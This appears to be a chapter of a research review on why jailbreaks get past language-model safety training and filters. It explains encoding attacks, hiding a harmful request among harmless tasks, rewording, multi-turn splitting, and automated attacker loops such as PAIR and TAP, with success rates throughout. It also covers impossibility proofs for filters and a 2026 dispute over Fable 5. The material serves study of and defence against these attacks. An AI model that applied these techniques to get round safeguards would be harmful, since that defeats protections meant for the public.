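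### Safety training covers less than the model understands

A jailbreak needs more than a filter that misses it. The target model must also answer, and its own safety training has gaps of a similar kind. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, called the problem mismatched generalization. A model learns to understand language from an enormous and varied body of text but learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It can therefore follow many kinds of input on which nobody has trained it to refuse. (They also described a second weakness, competing objectives, in which the attacker plays the model's training to be helpful against its training to be safe.)

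Wei and colleagues' clearest example is a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits. They encoded 32 harmful requests and sent them to two OpenAI models of the time. The weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly couldn't make sense of them, and gave unclear responses to 91% and harmful answers to 3%. The more capable GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave harmful answers to 34%. OpenAI hadn't published its training data, so the researchers had to infer the cause from the models' behaviour.

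Training against known attacks stopped some attacks but not others. In one study, Anthropic's Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but at least one of the 28 attack methods still worked for each of the 32 requests.

Wei and colleagues concluded that a model needs safeguards about as sophisticated as itself, which they called safety-capability parity. A filter can't flag a message it can't decode, though the taxi question requires inference rather than decoding. Operators usually want filters to be small and fast, so the target model will often be better at such inferences than the filter.

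Karne's table gives this idea some support. The guard that flagged the most indirect requests, gpt-oss-safeguard, has 120 billion parameters and reasons over a written policy, while Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard have 8 billion each. But WildGuard flagged nearly as many indirect requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard flagged the fewest direct ones, so capability can't be the whole explanation.

Newer models lack many of the weaknesses of older ones. As the 100 public prompts showed, four of the six open models that Pratap and colleagues tested refuse typical single-message jailbreaks on their own. But when the researchers split a harmful goal over four messages, the success rate on those four models ranged from 5% to 76%. The two tests used different prompts, so they don't precisely measure the effect of splitting the goal, but they do show that a model can refuse well in one format and poorly in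 another. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports a related effect, in which techniques that a model resists individually can succeed in combination. Google DeepMind tested successive versions of Gemini from early 2024 and reported in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that the models had become much more capable without a similar gain in robustness to injected instructions. Some had become easier to attack because they followed instructions better.

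A filter that understands requests as well as the model it protects may still miss implicit ones. In Karne's test, Gemma evidently understood the indirect requests, since it answered them, but they registered as less harmful in its activations. Karne measured how far each request lay towards the harmful side along the direction that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. For the 284 requests that Gemma refused in both the blunt and the direct version but answered in the indirect one, the reading fell between the direct and indirect versions by 2.4 times the standard deviation among ordinary messages.

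A filter built on the target model's own activations has access to everything the model has extracted from a prompt, so it should do well if matching the model's understanding is enough. Karne tested three such filters, which flagged 43% to 45% of indirect requests and 87% to 99% of openly harmful ones, much like the guards that read only text.

Because the model and its filters tend to miss the same requests, a filter's overall detection rate overstates what the filter adds. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15% of all the indirect requests but only 4% of those that Gemma answered, where a flag would have made a difference.

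### Hiding one request among several

An attacker can also leave a harmful request fairly recognisable and surround it with harmless ones. In an early form of this attack, tested in 2023, Wei and colleagues put a harmful request among many unrelated instructions. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 44% of the requests and Claude v1.3 to 47%, compared with 3% and 0% when the researchers asked directly.

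In *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Fengwei Tian and Ravi Tandon propose a mathematical model of why such a mixture might get past a filter. The model assumes *n* possible tasks, where task *i* has probability *e*ᵢ of being judged harmful on its own. The attacker's message combines *k* of these tasks into a bundle *B*, which includes the target task, the one the attacker wants done.

The filter knows which tasks are in the bundle but not which one is the target. The model assumes that any task on the list was equally likely to be the target and that the sender picked the other *k* − 1 at random. By Bayes' rule, each task in the bundle then has a 1/*k* chance of being the target, so the probability that the sender's intent is harmful is the mean of the individual probabilities:

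*r*(*B*) = (1/*k*) Σ *e*ᵢ, summed over the tasks in *B*.

The filter passes the bundle if *r*(*B*) is at or below a threshold *τ*.

Suppose a guest sends the party assistant one message with four tasks: name the venue, translate the menu, correct the spelling on a birthday card and suggest some songs. The venue question has a 0.98 probability of being harmful, and the others have 0.01 each. A filter that averages these probabilities and has a threshold of 0.3 would pass the message, because the mean is (0.98 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01)/4 = 0.2525. It would block the venue question alone (0.98), with one harmless task (0.495) or with two (0.333). Other ways of combining these probabilities give a very different result.

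| Rule for scoring the message | Venue question alone | With three harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the tasks | 0.98 | 0.2525 |
| Maximum of the tasks | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Chance that at least one task is harmful, if they are independent | 0.98 | 0.981 |

Tian and Tandon prove two main results about the mean. The first concerns perfect concealment, where the bundle's mean equals the mean of the whole list, so the bundle gives the filter no new information about the sender's intent. A bundle containing every task on the list always achieves this, but it buries the target task. They prove that deciding whether a bundle of limited size can achieve it is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of a given set of whole numbers add up to a given total. Here, the amounts by which the harmless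 tasks fall below the overall mean must add up to exactly the amount by which the target task exceeds it.

The second result is that getting under a threshold is easy. For any bundle size, adding the tasks with the lowest probabilities gives the lowest possible mean, so if that bundle is above the threshold, every other bundle of that size is too. An attacker can therefore try sizes in increasing order, and the first bundle that passes is the smallest possible. Perfect concealment is difficult, but the attacker doesn't need it because this kind of filter only checks a threshold.

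#### What the experiment tested

Tian and Tandon took 100 harmful requests from the public test set JailbreakBench and 50 harmless language tasks, such as translating a sentence. Llama Guard 3 estimated each task's probability of being harmful, which averaged 0.974 for the harmful requests and 0.006 for the harmless tasks. The researchers tested open models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. They used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to write 20 messages for each request at each bundle size from two to six tasks, with each message combining the tasks in the bundle. They counted a request as successful if at least one answer fulfilled it.

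On Qwen3-4B, asking directly succeeded for 3 of the 100 requests. Adding messages with two tasks raised the total to 86, and including every size up to six tasks raised it to 96. A version of the same model with different post-training was more resistant, with corresponding totals of 0, 35 and 73.

These figures don't test the theory of filters, because the researchers sent every message straight to the target model without filtering it. They calculated each bundle's score by averaging the scores of its separate tasks, and didn't report how Llama Guard rated the finished message. They estimated that perfect concealment would typically take about 9.7 tasks (the estimate allows fractions of a task), so even six tasks fell short.

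The figures don't isolate the effect of the added tasks either. Each request was tried once directly, but 20 times with two tasks and 100 times across all the bundle sizes. If each attempt had an independent 9% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed 85% of the time. Qwen3-32B also reworded the requests as it combined them, and in the published examples it added an academic pretext. A fair control would have given the attacker 20 reworded versions of each request with no added tasks. Given Karne's results, rewording alone would probably have a considerable effect.

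Adding tasks also has a drawback for the attacker. A small judge model scored how fully each answer carried out the original request, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The table gives the average scores over all attempts, including refusals.

| Responding model | Direct request | Two tasks | Six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.233 | 0.106 | 0.061 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.128 | 0.090 | 0.068 |
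| Qwen3-4B | 0.105 | 0.092 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.108 | 0.087 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.098 | 0.063 | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 0.135 | 0.114 | 0.112 |

On the first four models, the original request gets lost as the bundle grows, while the last two show no steady decline after the second task. Because the averages include refusals, they don't show whether the successful answers got worse. But on every model, the average bundled message scored lower than the direct request. If the scores are right, a typical bundled message was no better than simply asking, and the high overall success rates came from making many attempts, a few of which worked.

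#### Do real filters average?

The mean is the correct score only under the model's assumptions. The weakest assumption is that the sender is equally likely to really want any task in a bundle. Nobody who saw the venue question next to a request for song suggestions would assume that. A filter's operator also wants to know whether *any* part of the message is harmful, and the maximum score across tasks is a better guide to that than the mean. A filter that split the message into tasks and scored each one would catch the guest's bundle, though it would have more chances to raise a false alarm on a long message.

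Trained filters don't follow any of these rules exactly. They produce one score for the whole text, and nobody has written down how the parts contribute to it. The defended models that Li and colleagues tested behaved quite unlike a mean, which doesn't depend on the order of the tasks. They refused the second of two harmless questions far more often than the first. A single suspicious word could also raise refusals sharply, which is closer to how a maximum behaves. The mean is best understood as a simple description of dilution. It shows how harmless material could lower a filter's score, and how little of it would be needed, if every part of the message contributes to the score. One would have to measure whether this is true of a particular filter.

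Many implicit attacks spread the harm across several parts, whereas the model places it all in one task. If a guest scatters clues to the venue, such as the river view and the free parking, each clue might score 0.02, so both the mean and the maximum would be 0.02. No rule for combining the separate scores can detect the harm, because none of the scores reflects it.

Pratap and colleagues tested four-message attacks against a monitor that scored each message for evidence of harm, added up the scores instead of averaging them, and raised an alarm when the total crossed a threshold. Attacks succeeded in 2,526 of 6,000 conversations. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12% of those, compared with 15% of the conversations in which no attack succeeded. The scoring may explain part of the failure, since half of the runs used a simple keyword scorer. But when each message looks harmless by itself,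 the monitor has little evidence to add up.

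## What if the text does not show whether a request is harmful?

A better filter could catch many of the requests that current filters miss, because a careful reader can find the harm in their wording or in how their parts combine. Other requests have the same text whether or not the sender means harm. Suppose the host lets the party assistant give directions to the caterer but not to the guest of honour, and both ask which entrance to use on Saturday. A filter that checks only the question has to treat both people the same way.

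Security researchers call a capability dual use if it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Cybersecurity has many examples. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) mentions a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be routine testing or the first step of a break-in.

The user's stated purpose can't settle the question, because anybody can type a good reason. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused one request and carried out another that asked for identical actions, only because the opening remarks differed. They advise operators to judge the technical content and ignore the stated intent. That seems right for claims of good intent, but a filter should still consider an admission of bad intent, which is good evidence because few honest users would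 make one.

### Four categories and a safety margin

Anthropic trains Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories of cybersecurity request. In the table, an exploit is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and penetration testing is attacking a system, normally with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software | Block all |
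| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

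Even the first category is partly dual use. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some techniques in this category, such as evading detection, but prohibits them because they help attackers far more than they help defenders.

The blocked requests in the third category are largely the same as those in the safety margin, the probably benign requests that Anthropic blocks to miss fewer high-risk ones. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models.

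A margin like this blocks many legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops, because malicious requests are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones. Out of a million requests, the filter blocks 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. That is about 105 legitimate requests blocked for each malicious one.

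In general, if *p* is the malicious share of requests, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the number of legitimate requests blocked per malicious one is

(1 − *p*)*f* / (*pd*).

Raising *d* to 100% would only lower the figure from 105 to 100, while cutting *f* to 0.1% would lower it to about 11. The share of requests that are malicious matters just as much. If it were 1 in 100, as might be true of some narrow and suspicious topic, the filter would block about one legitimate request for every malicious one.

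A detection rate of 95% is optimistic for veiled requests. The four guard models that Karne tested caught between 15% and 59% of indirect requests at the same 1% false-alarm rate. At those rates, they would block between about 170 and 670 legitimate requests for each malicious one.

On these numbers, each increase in the margin is harder to justify than the last. Suppose a stricter threshold raises detection from 95% to 99% and false alarms from 1% to 3%. In a million requests, the filter stops four more malicious ones and blocks another 19,998 legitimate ones, or about 5,000 for each additional malicious request stopped. That could still be worthwhile if stopping each one prevents something terrible.

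The trade-off is starkest when the text is identical whoever sends it, because the filter must then block every copy or none. Let *H* be the harm done by answering a malicious sender and *B* the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate one. Blocking does more good than harm on average only if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

With 1 malicious sender in 10,000, *H* has to be more than 9,999 times *B*. So an operator can reasonably block one kind of request and allow another without knowing anything about who sent them.

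Linder and colleagues' framework can supply rough values for these quantities. To help estimate *H*, experts rate how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how harmful that attack could be and how much expertise the answer would replace. They also rate the benefit to defenders, which corresponds to *B*, and how often legitimate users make such requests, which helps estimate *p*. In the pair of requests that got different treatment, the user wanted the model to collect files containing credentials from cloud storage and then clear the access logs. The experts judged the potential harm moderate, the benefit to defenders limited and the request unusual for a legitimate user. The framework doesn't set a threshold, since that depends on how much risk an organisation will accept.

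### What users expect

People disagree about when a model should answer such requests. In November 2026, Xu, Ying and colleagues reported in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* an anonymous online survey of 95 people about seven everyday requests that could have an innocent or a harmful purpose. For example, someone might ask about common scams to find out whether a parent has fallen for one, or to run one. The researchers told respondents that refusing could turn away normal users and that answering could help malicious ones.

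| Subject of the request | Should answer | Unsure | Should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How scammers obtain personal data | 56.9% | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| Common scams | 53.7% | 32.6% | 13.7% |
| Gaslighting tactics | 49.5% | 37.9% | 12.6% |
| A burglary in the news | 47.4% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
| A hacked website in the news | 23.2% | 42.1% | 34.7% |
| A bomb made in a school laboratory | 12.6% | 21.1% | 66.3% |
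| Names of pornographic sites, to block them | 9.5% | 17.9% | 72.6% |

Two-thirds of the respondents also said that a model had at some point refused a request they considered legitimate, but this does not show how often over-refusal (the refusal of legitimate requests) happens. The survey is small, and respondents could only say whether a model should answer, not how. Xu and colleagues point out that a model may be able to give a limited answer that is useful and safe. For example, a list of warning signs helps someone who suspects a scam much more than it helps a scammer.

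The same study tested language models as filters. Each of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 screened 100 harmful requests, disguised in various ways, for a second copy of itself. On average, the filters let through 2% of the requests disguised as programming tasks but 75% of those reworded as questions about the past. Two versions of the researchers' own attack, which adds detail meant to make a request look ordinary, got 96% and 87% of requests past the filters. Without a filter, the two versions succeeded on 95% and 91% of requests, though the judge counted as a success any reply containing information that someone could plausibly misuse.

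Despite the paper's title, most of these attacks were distinguishable. When the researchers used OpenAI's o4-mini as a filter and gave it a description of the attack's typical features, it let through only 8% of one version of the attack on one test set and 10% on another. But they didn't measure how many legitimate requests the filter would block, and an honest user who explains a problem in detail may write similarly.

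### The Fable 5 dispute

A disagreement about a dual-use request led to the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. The disagreement was the second in a week about whether someone had jailbroken the model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Soon afterwards, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable's restrictions and posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, that Pliny had only coaxed the model past its own conversational refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model. It said the separate classifiers that guard the most dangerous subjects still worked. It added that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information.

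The Amazon report had much greater consequences. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on Thursday night to share its researchers' findings. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. On Friday evening the government sent Anthropic an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from both models. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable.

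The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote on X that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. This account comes from a secondary source, The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5*. But an official also told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and offered no details of the threat.

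They also disagree about what Amazon had found. On June 12, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws. It said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. An administration official countered that no other model surpassed Mythos. On that view, only Fable's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's abilities, so even a small gap in them deserves attention.

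In its fuller account on June 30, Anthropic confirmed that the model had also written code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. It still called the finding a borderline case that involved only routine defensive work, which weaker models had matched in its tests. But Anthropic later published categories that list exploit development as high-risk dual use, and said that it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. By that list, at least one of the model's answers was the kind that the safeguards should have stopped.

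Amazon's finding was a jailbreak if judged by what the safeguards were meant to withhold, even if the answer was harmless. Anthropic's own use of the word changed. Against Pliny, it argued that a true jailbreak has to give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Amazon's finding wouldn't meet that standard either, if Anthropic's tests are right. By June 30, Anthropic was classing all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 as minor ones. The label matters less than its consequences. Anthropic's strongest objection was that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt almost every new release, since every safeguard in the industry has some.

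The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests from legitimate users during routine coding and debugging.

Later that month, the non-profit FAR.AI tested how much it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Its report, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), found that the safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. This supports Anthropic's claim that Fable's safeguards were comparatively strong, though FAR.AI tested them after the repair.

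### Grading a jailbreak's severity

During the dispute, the company and the government had no common way to rate how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale that scores jailbreaks on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Experts work significantly faster, with severe consequences |
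| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The sum of the scores determines a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can't lower the level, but they can raise it if they think the sum understates the danger, for example because no fix will be available soon. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

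Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains nothing.

Amazon's finding would probably also rate CJS-0, given Anthropic's tests of other models, but those tests covered only the vulnerabilities in the report. Those were easy to find, so they can't show whether the same technique would have got Fable to find difficult ones, which is what the government had most reason to fear. A fair score would require trying the technique on harder targets.

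Who does the scoring also matters. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Adam Gleave complains that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but contest their severity, set their own timetables for fixing them and don't guarantee to act. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for many of these developers. A shared scale could reduce disputes over severity if outsiders can apply it too. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed its own scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that the scale covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment and resembles CVSS, the standard rating system for software vulnerabilities.

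### Why no filter of single texts can be complete

A severity scale helps to decide which gaps to fix first, but several theorists have asked whether a filter could ever close them all. A filter that depends only on the text cannot distinguish identical requests, so it must give the caterer and the guest of honour the same verdict. The formal arguments also cover cases where the harmful text differs from the harmless one but no filter can detect the difference.

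*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts with requests and replies that contain programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. No filter can therefore correctly sort every program into malicious or harmless. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and it doesn't prevent a filter from being right about most programs. Antivirus software is useful despite the same limit.

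Their second argument concerns replies in code. Suppose a guest and the party assistant agree that "blue" means the boathouse and "green" means the town hall. The reply "blue" then gives away the venue, but a filter that reads only the reply can't know that. To make this general, let *P* be the set of replies that a filter allows. Take any allowed reply *a* and any forbidden reply *b*. Some reversible code *g* turns *b* into *a*:

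*g*(*b*) = *a*.

If the user knows how to reverse *g*, then *a* conveys everything that *b* does, so the filter should forbid *a* too. The same reasoning applies to every allowed reply, so a consistent filter must allow everything or nothing.

The proof assumes that the model can apply any code the user specifies, which the models of 2023 did unreliably, and that the filter has no information about which code is in use. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the result doesn't hold for a filter that also reads the prompt, since the user had to explain the code there. But such a filter still has to determine what the instructions in the prompt will do, which is again the problem of judging programs.

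The third argument needs no code, because a user can ask for harmless parts in separate conversations and put them together afterwards. Even a filter that allows only the replies "yes" and "no" can leak a secret this way. If there are eight possible venues, three well-chosen yes/no questions identify the right one, and each further question doubles the number of venues the guest can tell apart. No single conversation needs to contain anything objectionable, unlike in the bundle model, where one message contains the whole harmful task. But the user must know which parts to ask for and how they fit together, so a model that supplies the parts has not necessarily given away the whole.

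Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, base their argument on the difference in computing power between a filter and the model it protects. They use a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a known amount of time to solve but is quick to set. The solver has to compute

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

by squaring *r* over and over, *t* times, and keeping only the remainder after division by *n* each time. As far as anyone knows, there is no shortcut without the two prime numbers whose product is *n*. The person who set the puzzle knows them.

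For example, if *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, squaring 2 ten times modulo 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Someone who knows the primes can multiply 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 to get 60, divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16 directly. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large *t*, the difference in effort becomes enormous.

In Ball and colleagues' construction, the sender locks a harmful request with such a puzzle and hides the result in the random choices made in writing an ordinary prompt. A filter that runs too briefly to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one. The model runs long enough to solve it, so it recovers the request and carries it out. Ball and colleagues prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is at least one model and one sender that can defeat every filter that runs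 much faster than the model.

Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof is contrived. Nothing in the prompt tells it to look for a hidden puzzle, so somebody must have built it to do so. The theorem is therefore a warning about models that nobody can inspect, and doesn't show that today's filters fail against ordinary models in this way. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the model's internals. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on replies, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. That proof requires a kind of harm that no efficient program can recognise from the text. The party venue example doesn't meet this requirement, because a filter can easily check a reply for the venue's name.

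Ball and colleagues conclude that safety can't come from filters outside the model, so the model itself has to exercise judgement. That conclusion is reasonable for hidden instructions, which the model has to decode before it can follow them. It doesn't help when harmless and malicious users send identical requests, because even a very intelligent model can't tell from the question about Saturday's entrance who is asking.

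### Using context, identity and history

If the text lacks the necessary information, the operator has to get it from somewhere else. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating this as a computer security problem. Security engineers have long controlled access and monitored users to manage risks they can't eliminate. For example, the host could give the caterer a separate login and let the assistant discuss directions only with someone using that login.

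Anthropic takes this approach to high-risk dual use. It says a legitimate penetration test differs from an attack in who is doing the work and under what authorization. Fable's classifiers can't establish either, so they block such requests, while a small number of trusted partners can use Mythos 5 instead. Vetting lowers *p*, the malicious share in the earlier calculation, among the people who get access, so answering them can be worthwhile even when answering everybody would be too dangerous.

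Context helps only if it comes through a channel the sender can't write to. A letter of authorization pasted into the prompt doesn't help, because a dishonest user can paste one too. Even a verified identity doesn't guarantee good intentions, and the account may be stolen. Identity is also hard to verify at scale. The June directive shut out everyone because Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time.

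A user's history can reveal a pattern that no single message contains, but the operator has to keep records to find it. Anthropic required customers to let it retain their Fable data for 30 days so it could investigate jailbreaks, and acknowledged that this harmed its customer relationships. In September it introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that these safeguards combine automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention.

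## How does an automated attacker find an implicit attack?

An automated attacker works much like a guest who wants the party's address and asks the assistant twenty questions, basing each new question on the replies that came closest to naming the venue. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) distinguishes an attack's search strategy, which generates and selects candidate prompts, from its carrier strategy, which packages the harmful intent. The same search can produce explicit or implicit attacks, depending on what the score rewards and what the designers let the attacker write.

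### The loop and its score

Most systems repeat four steps. The attacker model writes a prompt for a harmful goal, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the attacker uses the result to write a better prompt. Some developers only give the attacker a record of its earlier attempts, while others retrain it on them.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, write the aim as an optimisation problem. In slightly different notation, let *g* be a goal from a set *G*, *x* the prompt that the attacker *A* writes for it, *y* the reply of the target *T*, and *S* the judge's score. The task is to find the attacker that maximises

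E[*S*(*x*, *y*)], where *g* ∼ *G*, *x* ∼ *A*(*g*) and *y* ∼ *T*(*x*),

subject to *f*ᵢ(*x*, *y*, *g*) ≤ *c*ᵢ for each condition *i*.

E stands for the expected, or average, score. An average is necessary because both models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates this average for a single prompt by having a model answer several times and counting the harmful replies.

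The expected score doesn't require the prompt to be implicit, so that requirement has to come from the conditions, which typically concern fluency, closeness to the original request and whether a filter flags the prompt. Fluency rules out gibberish but still allows an open demand for the venue. Closeness keeps the attacker from drifting to harmless questions that the target answers, but it also pulls the wording back towards the open request. Only a penalty for being flagged rewards implicit wording directly. Wen and colleagues used one when they rewarded their model for getting implied insults past a classifier.

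The target's refusals can have a similar effect. If the target refuses open requests, they score badly and the attacker has to try something else, which may be an implicit request or an open one with a better pretext. The expected score does not favor either one.

Each condition can also make the attacker succeed less often. Hu and colleagues measured how closely prompts resembled real users' messages, using the perplexity of a model trained on such messages. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering the attacker towards natural text raised this measure only from 0.475 to 0.498, but cut the average success rate from 21.1% to 12.6%.

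### Revising a prompt within one session

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, the simplest version of the loop. The attacker model gets a goal and instructions based on one of three persuasive styles: logical appeal, appeal to authority or role-play. It also gets all its earlier prompts with the replies and scores, and explains how each new prompt is meant to improve on the last. The target receives each prompt in a new conversation, so it can't detect the earlier attempts.

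PAIR used at most 90 queries for each of 100 goals. It succeeded on 88% of the goals against the open model Vicuna and 48% against GPT-4, but only 4% against Llama 2 and none against Claude 2.1. The models tested were from 2023 and early 2024. At the time, the small number of queries was as notable as the success rate, since the white-box search for gibberish strings used about 256,000 per goal.

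Chao and colleagues compared six possible judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 prompts and replies. GPT-4's labels matched the experts' most often, but it labeled 16% of the harmless replies as jailbreaks. The researchers chose Llama Guard, which mislabeled only 7% of the harmless replies but missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, so the reported success rates are conservative. Missed jailbreaks also affect the search, because the attacker stops when the judge detects a success and otherwise keeps revising a prompt that already worked.

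*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extends PAIR to explore several revisions at once. In each round of the method, called TAP, the attacker writes several variants, and an evaluator model discards the unpromising ones before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, and the evaluator keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round.

Against GPT-4 Turbo, the full method succeeded on 84% of goals, compared with 48% when it used only one variant per round. Without discarding, the success rate was within 12 points of the full method's, but the attack needed nearly twice as many queries. The extra variants therefore brought most of the additional successes, while discarding mainly saved queries.

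Neither method scores concealment, which helps to explain why the harmful request stays visible in PAIR's prompts. A filter can still influence the search if it is part of the target, because a blocked reply counts as a failure. Mehrotra and colleagues found that TAP kept a high success rate against models protected by Llama Guard. The filter in that test checked the replies, so it favored harmless-looking answers rather than harmless-looking prompts.

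Both attackers also lose what they have learned when the session ends. An attacker that gets the venue from the party assistant on the nineteenth attempt will start over with the next assistant. Retraining the attacker preserves what it learned across sessions.

### Training the attacker on its best attempts

Jiang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Progressive Red Teaming*, trained an attacker model specifically to hide intentions. They first trained it on 300 harmful requests paired with disguised versions that had got past GPT-4o mini. In each later round, they dropped requests that the target would answer when asked openly, so that any success would be due to the disguise. The attacker wrote several disguised versions of each remaining request, and the researchers added the most effective ones to its training data.

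To choose them, they scored the target's replies for safety and helpfulness, looking for replies that were unsafe and useful to the person asking. A single score can be badly misleading. In their comparison, the gibberish-string attack had a conventional success rate of 38.8% on GPT-4o, but human evaluators found it effective only 1% of the time. An attacker trained on the conventional measure would learn mostly from attacks that had failed.

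#### A worked case: learning to reword

Huang and colleagues' attacker in *Rewrite to Jailbreak* learns in a similar way but changes only the wording of a request. It is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, and it keeps a list of attempts for each harmful request. In each round, the researchers train it on the best rewrites so far, which makes similar ones more likely. It then rewrites its best attempts, the target replies to the new versions, and these join the list with their scores.

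GPT-3.5 Turbo acts as judge. It gives one to five points for the harmfulness of the reply and one to five for the rewrite's similarity to the original request, and the total determines the ranking. For the party assistant, the scores might look like this:

| Guest's question | Reply | Harm | Similarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the secret party? | Refuses | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Which address should I give the taxi driver? | Names the venue | 5 | 4 | 9 |
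| What is on the menu? | Describes the menu | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The harm score alone would rank the first and last questions equally. With the similarity score, the attacker can tell that the menu question isn't worth pursuing. But adding the two scores gives the refused open question 6 points, the same as a loosely related question that draws a mildly harmful answer (3 + 3). Multiplying them would give 5 and 9, which better reflects the attacker's progress.

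Neither score rewards concealment, but the rewrites tend to be implicit because the target refuses blunt wording and the attacker's task is only to reword the request. As a result, the rewrites resemble the original requests in length and perplexity, while PAIR's and TAP's prompts are noticeably longer.

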